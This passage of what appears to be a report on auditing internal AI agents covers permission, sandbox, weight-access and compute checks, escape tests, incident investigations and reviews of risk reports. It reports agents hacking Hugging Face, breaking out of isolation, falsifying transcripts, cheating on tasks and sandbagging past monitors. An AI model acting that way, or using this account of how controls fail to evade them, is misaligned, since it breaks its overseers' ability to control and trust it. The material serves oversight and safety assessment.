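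Each rate has to be measured on the transcripts that the previous stage passed on. Reviewers who recognise 70% of all staged attacks may recognise a smaller share of the subtle ones that a monitor barely flagged. Uncertainty in any one rate also carries into the total. If the 80% comes from catching 40 of 50 attempts, the total could lie anywhere from about 42% to 56%, even if the other two figures are exact.

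Testing the whole sequence avoids the multiplication. If the assessor stages 50 attempts and staff recognise 25 in time, the estimate is again 50%, with an interval of 37% to 63%. The interval is wider, but the result includes failures between stages, such as a flag sent to someone who has left the company.

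## Checking permissions, sandboxes and access to model weights

If staff notice only half of harmful attempts in time, the damage from the other half depends largely on what the agent can reach. An agent that can edit one code repository may ruin it, while an agent with an engineer's full access might copy a model's weights or start a training run. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says of agents in general that the potential damage from a failure grows with the trust and permissions users have granted.

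Limits on access also work even if nobody recognises bad intent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of credentials that never enter a sandbox. An agent inside the sandbox can't steal them, whatever its reason for trying.

### Least privilege

Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task needs, and only until the task ends. The table applies this rule to an agent fixing a bug in the software that filters training data.

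| Kind of access | Enough for the task | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Editing one code repository and running its tests | Browsing the open web, or sending messages as an employee |
| Credentials | A token that works only on that repository and expires the same day | The engineer's own login |
| Data | A small sample for testing | Permission to change the full training data |
| Compute | One ordinary machine for a few hours | Permission to reserve any idle AI chips |
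| Training runs | None, because a person starts any run that uses the new code | Permission to start or change a run |

An agent that can start training runs could influence the next model as well as its own task. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers have robust tools to detect egregious misuse of compute by internal agents, such as unauthorised training runs.

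Strict limits slow work down, and agents are useful partly because they can decide for themselves how to do a task. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, and it relies on hard limits to cap the damage. An assessor should therefore expect some broad permissions. For each one, the developer should be able to explain why the agent needs it and what would limit the damage from a mistake.

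### Comparing the policy with the settings

The assessor first checks whether the settings in force match the developer's written rules, such as which agents must run in a sandbox and which websites they may visit. A script can usually check every setting, so the assessor does not need to sample. The assessor should then use an agent's own account to try a few forbidden but harmless actions, such as opening an empty file in a restricted folder, because a setting can look correct and have no effect.

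Some developers already automate part of this checking. For example, Anthropic runs tests to confirm that machines that should not be able to exchange traffic can't. The assessor can compare the list of such tests with the rules and look for rules that no test covers.

If the settings match the policy, staff were following it on the day of the check, but the policy may still be too loose. Charnock and colleagues suggest checking whether agents that run outside sandboxes have tasks or access that call for stronger containment. Settings also drift from the policy as engineers make small changes, so the developer could run the assessor's script every night and report any new mismatch.

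### Finding every identity that can reach the weights

The assessor begins by listing every place that holds a copy of the weights, including backups, research clusters and the servers that run the model. For each place, the assessor lists the identities that can read the files. An identity is any account that the developer's systems recognise, whether a person, a program or an agent uses it. The list should also include identities that could give themselves read access or change the software that handles the weights. There may be many more of these, and they are easier to overlook.

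The assessor can check the list against access logs. The list is incomplete if an account that isn't on it read the weights in the past 90 days. If every account in the logs is on the list, the assessor can be fairly confident about the storage locations it examined, but it could still have missed an unrecorded copy. Anthropic gave no figures for its cut in accounts with standing access, but an assessor could publish the number before and after the cut without naming any account.

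Checking a random sample of credentials can show whether a developer generally limits access well, but it can easily miss rare exceptions. Suppose a developer has 20,000 credentials, and the assessor examines 300 at random and finds none with broader access than its job requires. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, the assessor can be about 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the credentials are too broad. But 1% of 20,000 is 200 credentials, and a single one that opens the weights may be enough for a theft. If exactly one credential is too broad, the sample has only a 1.5% chance of including it.

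The assessor should therefore use software to test whether each of the 20,000 credentials reaches a known copy of the weights. If 140 do, a person should examine every one of them and ask why it needs that access, which takes about three working days at ten minutes each. A random sample is enough for the rest, because one overly broad credential there would do less harm and the assessor mainly wants to know how careful the developer is.

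### How agents gain and lose access

An agent's permissions may expand within days. The assessor should sample recent increases and find out who requested each one, who approved it, and when it ended. If one agent made the request and another approved it, no person checked it. The official records contain only changes made through the official process, so the assessor should also compare last month's settings with today's and look for unrecorded changes.

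Developers can easily forget to revoke access, because an old key that still works doesn't interrupt anyone's work. The Next Web reports that contractors obtained an API key and used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks. An agent that found a forgotten key would benefit from the same delay in revoking access. To measure the delay, the assessor can request temporary access for a test agent, end its task, and try the credential every hour until it stops working.

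Subagents need a separate check. ai.rud.is describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in which an agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources started subagents with their permission checks turned off. Nobody was logging the first agent's activity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists it as a case of "unmonitored unrestricted agents". A subagent should never have more access than the agent that started it, and the assessor can test this by trying to start one that does. It is also worth finding out who can turn off permission checks and whether anyone receives an alert when that happens.

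### Accounting for compute

If an agent secretly runs copies of a model or trains a new one on the developer's chips, the extra use should appear when the assessor compares total chip use with approved jobs.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 AI chips. In a 168-hour week, it has 1,680,000 chip-hours available. Approved jobs account for 1,600,000 of them, and idle time and repairs for another 70,000. The remaining 10,000 chip-hours are only 0.6% of the total, but they could keep about 60 chips running all week. If one copy of the model needs eight chips, that is enough for seven copies.

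The unexplained remainder in the accounts probably has an ordinary cause, such as a job that somebody recorded under the wrong project. But until the developer finds the cause, the assessor can't use the accounts to rule out a rogue deployment of up to seven copies. The assessor should report the size of the remainder, since any smaller rogue deployment could go unnoticed.

Matching totals would still not reveal unauthorised work inside an approved job. The assessor can look for such work by comparing each job's planned and actual compute use, and by investigating discrepancies such as a two-day job that is still running on the fifth day. Compute accounts also don't cover chips outside the company, where an agent might run stolen weights. The records may not be good enough for these checks, since METR found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track internal compute use.

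### Trying to get out of the sandbox

In an escape test, an agent tries to break out of its sandbox, so the developer and assessor need to agree on safeguards first. Anthropic set out a suitable procedure in August 2026 for organisations that test the hacking skills of its unreleased models. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the test, which runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

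Anthropic also advises testing at length, because an evaluation may run hundreds or thousands of times. If a model escapes in one run out of 500 on average, a test of 20 runs has a 4% chance of revealing the problem, while a test of 1,000 runs has an 86% chance.

This procedure needs some changes for internal agents, which often need connections to other systems to work. Those connections may be the weakest part of the sandbox, so a test without them would be safer but could miss the main problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent that has taken over its own workload, or a service that supports it, could then reach the internet or other internal networks. Engineers can give a test agent control of the workload or service at the start, so it doesn't have to find a real flaw first, and use a harmless server as its target. The assessor should also record whether anyone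 notices an escape and how long that takes.

One escape refutes a claim that the sandbox contains agents of that ability. Failed attempts are harder to interpret, because a misaligned model might fail on purpose. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that Astra, when prompted, could underperform on tests in ways that evaded monitors designed to catch this. Human specialists should therefore attack the sandbox as well.

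Configuration errors may be a more common problem than models breaking out of sandboxes. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. Among evaluations that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. The monitors could have missed something, but the result suggests that an assessor short of time should check the sandbox's configuration before trying to break it.

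### Evidence that should stay on site

Much of the evidence from these checks would help someone trying to steal the weights. A list of accounts with access to the weights would show an attacker which accounts to target. Sandbox configurations, network rules and the details of any escape that still works are just as sensitive. All of this should stay on the developer's machines. The assessor can normally take away the number of accounts or settings it examined, the dates, and its conclusion on each claim.

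Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of the assessment team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. That seems risky if the developer's own model writes the summary, since the material concerns the controls on that model.

Assessors have already seen some material that the public can't. Citing public safety, Anthropic removed part of its February report's description of how a second employee approves access to weights. METR (2026) reviewed a version of that report containing five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public one.

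### What is known of current practice

In February, Anthropic said that some but not all of its autonomous coding agents ran in sandboxes. Employees occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted tools. In August, OpenAI announced that it required stronger isolation for workloads that run untrusted code, including code written by a model. The requirement also applies to software that could be compromised while processing a model's output.

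The two statements are hard to compare, although OpenAI's rule sounds stricter. Anthropic was describing its practice six months earlier, while OpenAI was announcing a requirement it had only started to implement. A significant number of OpenAI's workloads were still paused until staff could move them to the new environments. An assessor would want to know which OpenAI workloads still run model-written code without the required isolation. At Anthropic, it would be more useful to ask what the agents outside sandboxes can reach.

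Both companies have also worked on the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and wants its network to withstand the compromise of any single workload or supporting service. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. These changes are sensible, but the companies' descriptions don't show how fully staff have implemented them.

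As of September 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tried to examine security controls and permissions for internal agents, and they were unsure how one would work in practice. The procedure described here therefore draws more on ordinary computer security than on experience at AI developers. METR's team at Anthropic, which arrived in October, appears to have broad enough access to attempt it. OpenAI's four pilots mainly concern other subjects.

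### Thieves and agents

Developers designed much of their protection for model weights to stop outside thieves, who first have to get into the company. An internal agent is already inside with the developer's approval, often with valid credentials. The table lists several controls from Anthropic's February report. The last column is a judgement based on how each control works.

| Control | Effect on an outside thief | Likely effect on an internal agent |
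|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys for logging in | Prevent most theft through fake login pages | Little, if the agent already has a valid session |
| Access only from approved devices and networks | Makes stolen credentials useless elsewhere | Little, because the agent's requests already come from inside |
| Only approved software on employees' devices | Blocks most malware | Some, though the agent may misuse approved software |
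| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Limits how long stolen credentials work | Depends on whether the agent's credentials renew automatically |
| Approval by a second employee | Prevents one stolen account from opening the weights | Strong, if a person reads each request and no agent can approve it |
| Limits on outgoing data | Make copying slow and easier to notice | Much the same |

Limits on outgoing data don't help against a rogue deployment on the developer's own systems, because the weights never leave them. For this risk, the assessor should pay more attention to who can start jobs and whether all compute use is accounted for.

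According to Anthropic's February report, its programme is meant to protect model weights from most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not from "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An agent that maintains the servers running a model would fit this definition, though Anthropic probably had people in mind. An assessor should ask whether Anthropic has any agents like this, because Anthropic did not claim that its programme would stop insiders with that much access.

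Assessors can still reuse a good deal of evidence from conventional security audits. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with all three. These audits can provide evidence about physical security, staff accounts, logging and how changes are approved.

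The assessor has to check which period and systems an audit covered, and whether the auditor looked at automated accounts. For example, evidence that a company closed the accounts of 25 departing employees on time is little evidence of whether it controls the thousands of credentials that agents use. Ordinary audits also don't usually test whether a capable model can escape from a sandbox.

A developer's internal auditors may have relevant evidence that an outside assessor lacks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists access controls, logging, secure compute and weight protection as subjects they could examine. Because internal auditors are at the company all year, they could show an outside assessor how permissions changed between the assessor's visits.

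Earlier penetration tests are also worth reusing, depending on what access the testers started with. Charnock and colleagues suggest attacking the protections around model weights as either an outsider or a misaligned internal model would. If the testers started only from the public internet, the assessor should repeat the test from an agent's account, with the permissions that agent normally has.

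## Investigating after an incident

A real incident can reveal weaknesses that a staged test would miss, because the agents choose the target and nobody has agreed on safe limits. But an investigator must rely on whatever records survive, and the agents may have altered them. METR and Redwood Research faced both problems when they investigated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 from inside OpenAI.

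### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of these tasks have never been solved by any model, and some are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had found those answers.

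Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Some controls did not apply to these tests. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. The tests also lacked the instructions and action reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products, and its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding.

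Other controls raised alarms, but staff did not act firmly enough. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service that hosted the board. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day. Hugging Face had shut them out by 13 July, six days before an alert about its own systems prompted OpenAI to investigate.

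OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but in June people received a warning and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An assessor could test that rule with a staged alert.

### The investigation, visit by visit

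METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on 29 July. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, started work at OpenAI that evening.

The terms limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The terms excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's response, and how training had produced the behaviour.

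The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

After the planned two days, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each return visit substantially changed what they could conclude.

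| Visit | Records available | What the investigators learned about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; 1.2 million message-board entries, which arrived late on the last day | They knew too little about the data to draw confident conclusions |
| 5 to 6 August | The same transcripts and entries, with more time to study them | The transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity, which OpenAI later put at roughly 30% |
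| 15 to 16 August | About 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, for a total of about 1,300 | The transcripts contained over 90% of the relevant activity, and agents had falsified some of them |

To measure how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the action that produced each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they could trace only three of those to an author. On the third visit, they found the exact action for 93 of 100 messages and the likely agent for another six.

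The 95% interval for 93 out of 100 is 86% to 97%, which fits METR's estimate that the transcripts include a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check can't reveal agents that never used the board. The investigators found some communication elsewhere but thought it was a small minority.

### How far to trust the records

Nearly 10% of the activity is missing, and the missing part may not be a random sample. Some of it disappeared in resets of the agents' computing environments. Agents tried to trigger such resets, and at least one considered doing so to remove evidence of cheating. METR saw no sign that any succeeded by 13 July.

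At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records of what an agent did or what result it received. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would be harder to spot. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts can be true only if those graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts given to the investigators. Before relying on any log, an investigator should find out who or what could have written to it.

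OpenAI copied the message board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR could not rule out that agents had changed the messages, but thinks this unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do so.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). They delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attacking agent had disguised it as harmless.

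METR noticed no deliberate lying by the analysis agents, but was not confident that it would have detected any. It also said the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the agents.

These weaknesses affect some conclusions much more than others. The messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own account provide strong evidence that hundreds of agents cooperated to attack the company. The agents' motives are less certain. An analysis agent classified 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as interested in how the test was scored, but the investigators did not have time to check its classifications carefully.

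The investigators also found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. This finding is fairly convincing, because analysis agents that were charitable to the attackers would have had good reason to highlight a warning. The finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving people is less convincing, because charitable analysis agents could easily have overlooked such thoughts and the attackers may not have written all of them down.

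OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and said that even its own researchers had no access to it. The investigators could therefore study what the agents had done, but could not change the circumstances to see whether the agents would have behaved differently.

### Were the terms too narrow?

Critics argued that the team was too small and that its questions left out much of what mattered, including the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. Some also objected to calling the work independent when OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same people again.

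The investigators wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. They also said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, and they praised it for sharing more data when they asked.

The critics are right that the investigation's scope doesn't allow anyone to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or what in training caused the behaviour. Their case on independence is more mixed. OpenAI had considerable control over the text, but it also supplied the data that showed its first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside analysis was 91 pages long and that OpenAI's own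 report, published the same day, was 37.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go further, with outside experts able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers misbehaved, for example by acting against users' intentions or faking results. It would reserve deep investigations for the worst incidents.

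### Anthropic investigates itself

Axios reports that Meta and Anthropic also disclosed cases in which their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's cases are a useful comparison because the company could run experiments that METR could not run at OpenAI.

All the cases involved security tests built by the same outside partner, which Anthropic named as Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It found a fourth in August, after it assembled transcripts for METR and discovered a set that its earlier search had missed. The fourth incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

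Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the internet was real, and pursued their tasks recklessly.

Much of the evidence came from restarting a model partway through an incident and editing what it saw. Claude Mythos 5 continued to take harmful actions when the edits made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the edits made this unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when it saw clues that the attack was unauthorised.

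The most informative result came from an internal research model that, in the original incident, stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted it from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. An investigator with only the transcript would probably have thought the model more cautious than it was.

Anthropic also tested whether newer controls would have caught the three main incidents. Its live blocking monitors did well. Its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's references to a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. This is a good reason to ask OpenAI for the detailed results behind its claim about what its monitoring would have caught.

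Anthropic was investigating itself, however, and had studied only three of the four incidents in depth. Its assessment also left out a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic explains that in this case Mythos 5 had been given internet access intentionally and took unauthorised actions. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI offered in July.

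### What to arrange beforehand

Charnock and colleagues argue that agreeing on access in advance would speed up an investigation, and that assessors who already know the developer's systems would work faster. The OpenAI case supports this. Until their third visit, the investigators thought that one important agent's name referred to a phase of a project.

The developer should preserve records as soon as a serious alert arrives, in storage that no agent's credentials can open or change. The records should include the time of every action. OpenAI's transcripts lacked these times, so the investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The investigator should also choose the search used to select transcripts, because the first set OpenAI selected contained less than a third of the relevant activity.

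A developer has good reason to cut off access to a model that has just attacked another company, but it can keep an encrypted copy and agree in advance on who may authorise supervised use of it on isolated machines. Otherwise, nobody can run the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's explanation.

The AI analysis at OpenAI cost roughly $300 per transcript, and the investigators needed OpenAI to raise their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. Few non-profits could easily pay for such analysis, and relying on the developer's credits encourages them to use the developer's model. An independent fund could pay for a second model from another company. Investigators could also plant known examples of bad behaviour among the transcripts to measure how many each model finds.

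The right to publish is easiest to secure before an incident, when neither side knows how embarrassing the findings will be. The agreement should specify what the developer may redact and how quickly it must respond. OpenAI took five days to return its comments and redactions after the second visit. The report came out ten days after the third visit.

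## Judging the overall risk

Tests of monitoring, permissions and sandboxes produce separate findings, such as a catch rate for one kind of sabotage and a list of accounts that can read the weights. A board or a regulator will want to know whether these findings together show that the risk from internal agents is low enough to keep using the agents. An assessor can review the developer's own answer or use its own evidence to reach one, and METR has done both.

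### How METR reviews an argument

METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports by splitting each report's argument into claims. For each claim, it judges whether Anthropic supplied enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. It calls a problem minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant problem adds real uncertainty but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical problem probably would.

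These judgements are worth keeping separate because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about a different danger, that a model might automate research. METR thought the survey results Anthropic cited were little evidence either way, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, so its agreement is not evidence that the report's argument was sound.

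### October 2025: a model too weak to do much harm

Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". They made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction to the next. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two.

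Anthropic gave METR unpublished material: the full text of its report, a draft review by an internal team that looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a capability threshold. It also let METR speak to Apollo Research about tests of an early version of the model.

METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because a model that loses reward for voicing bad intentions may learn to keep quiet about them. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic doesn't seem to have known this before METR asked, and a reader of the public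 version could not have found it out.

The answer mattered for METR's main disagreement. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, in which case finding none in its written reasoning would be weak evidence that there was none. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models, and didn't think it created much risk, because the model was so limited. So even in this first review, the verdict relied on the model's limited capabilities wherever the evidence about its goals was weak.

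METR had to take several things on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, which helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. It wanted to check the company's written assurances by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but by publication it had interviewed only one, who did not substantially contradict them. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own transcripts, but decided against it because the transcripts did not contain the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect. Its view of the monitors therefore depended on evidence from Anthropic.

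### March 2026: doubts about the alignment tests

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating, on the strength of four claims:

- Anthropic's current training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous coherent goals.
- Its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals.
- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
- The model's limited skill made ambitious harm very difficult under the existing security and monitoring.

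METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall rating and with three of these claims, but marks as "uncertain" the claim that the model could not have fooled the assessment.

One reason was that models can probably recognise artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how often this happened or how it affected behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough, because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. An assessment that misses cheating could also miss a model plotting a catastrophe, although the two behaviours are very different.

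METR accepted the claim about limited skill but criticised the evidence for it. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR suspected that the follow-up had pressured them. METR also had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently without written reasoning, and expected that Opus 4.6 could too.

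Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In one answer, it admitted to methodological problems in its SHADE-Arena experiments, which meant the model was probably worse at hidden side tasks than the report stated. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about the report's other experiments. This seems the right response, because an error missed before publication casts doubt on the other experiments whether or not it favours the developer.

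METR still depended on Anthropic for much of the evidence. For instance, Anthropic had used a model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power, and the scan failed on 4% of them. METR was reassured when Anthropic said that its own basic human review had found nothing more worrying in those environments than in the rest.

METR also admits in the review that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Public use provides evidence because millions of people try things no tester would think of. But it provides no evidence about quiet sabotage of Anthropic's research, which outside users could not notice, and there is no public use to learn from when a model stays inside the company.

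### October 2026: agreement with a weak argument

By August, Anthropic had such a model. The company's next risk report covered the unreleased Model 2 as well as Claude Mythos 5, for the period up to 15 July. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims to support the new rating and distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. The right-hand column is a judgement about what each claim mostly relies on.

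| Anthropic's claim | What it mostly relies on |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited ability |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Alignment |
| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely | Alignment |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low | Alignment |
| Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Controls |
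| Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Controls |
| The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Completeness |
| Risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers is low | Security against people |

Anthropic is only somewhat confident that its controls would hold against a thoroughly misaligned model, so for that case it relies on such a model being very unlikely to exist or too clumsy to succeed.

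In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

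So METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but shifted most of the support for it to the first claim in the table. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, a 10% chance that such a model has the covert skill to cause a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that the controls fail to stop it. With these made-up numbers, the overall risk is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.08%.

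Suppose a reviewer distrusts the alignment tests and the monitoring, and puts those chances at 10% and 80%. The risk rises to 0.8%, which some people would still call low, but it is now that low mainly because the models lack skill. If the next model has a 90% chance of being skilled enough, the risk rises to 7.2% even if its goals and the controls stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledge that their review was limited. They describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They began before Anthropic offered evaluators deeper access and did not benefit from it. They therefore took every measurement in the report on trust, including the catch rates and the alignment test results. In 2025, METR had at least checked some of the company's statements with an employee.

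The reviewers were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher level of risk. This matters because their agreement that the risk is low is informative only to the extent that they would have disagreed if it were high. Suppose that before the review there was a 10% chance that the risk was high. If reviewers would call the risk low 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high, their agreement lowers that chance only to about 7%. If they would call a high risk low just 20% of the time, their agreement would lower it to about 2%.

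Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the same report with much better access, drawing on a private version and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a more definite disagreement than the October review could support on its subject. The topics differ, so access may not be the whole explanation, but reviewers with extensive data can judge whether a particular threshold was probably crossed, while those who see only the developer's report can mostly judge whether its argument is convincing.

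Anthropic's rating moved by one step over the year, but METR's opinion of the supporting argument fell much further. In 2025, METR found the evidence rigorous enough to support the conclusion. By October 2026, it agreed with the conclusion despite the report. Some of this decline is probably because the last reviewers could check so little. The rest is to be expected as models improve, because an argument that could once rely on models being weak now needs good evidence about alignment and controls.

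### Building an argument from scratch

The developer's choice of questions also limits a review. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would prefer outsiders to form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do.

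Cotra helped to lead METR's Frontier Risk Report and understandably prefers this approach, but her objection is still a good one. It is weaker against an assessor who turns a vague assurance into testable claims before starting, though even those claims begin from something the developer chose to say. The report started instead from a question that none of the four developers had set, which was whether their internal agents could begin a rogue deployment and how far it would get.

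METR gathered the evidence in February and March 2026. It tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked the companies in a detailed questionnaire how they used and monitored their agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence. The table arranges this evidence under the three parts of METR's argument.

| Question | Main evidence | What METR found |
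|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and companies' accounts of internal use | Agents finished software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was cheap to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
| Motive: would they try? | Incidents from public reports, from the companies in confidence and from METR's own tests; the incentives that training creates | Agents routinely deceived or overstepped to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
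| Opportunity: could they succeed against the controls? | Companies' accounts of their monitoring, tests of models without written reasoning, and Rein's three weeks at Anthropic | Monitors caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be fooled or disabled |

### Why small and not large

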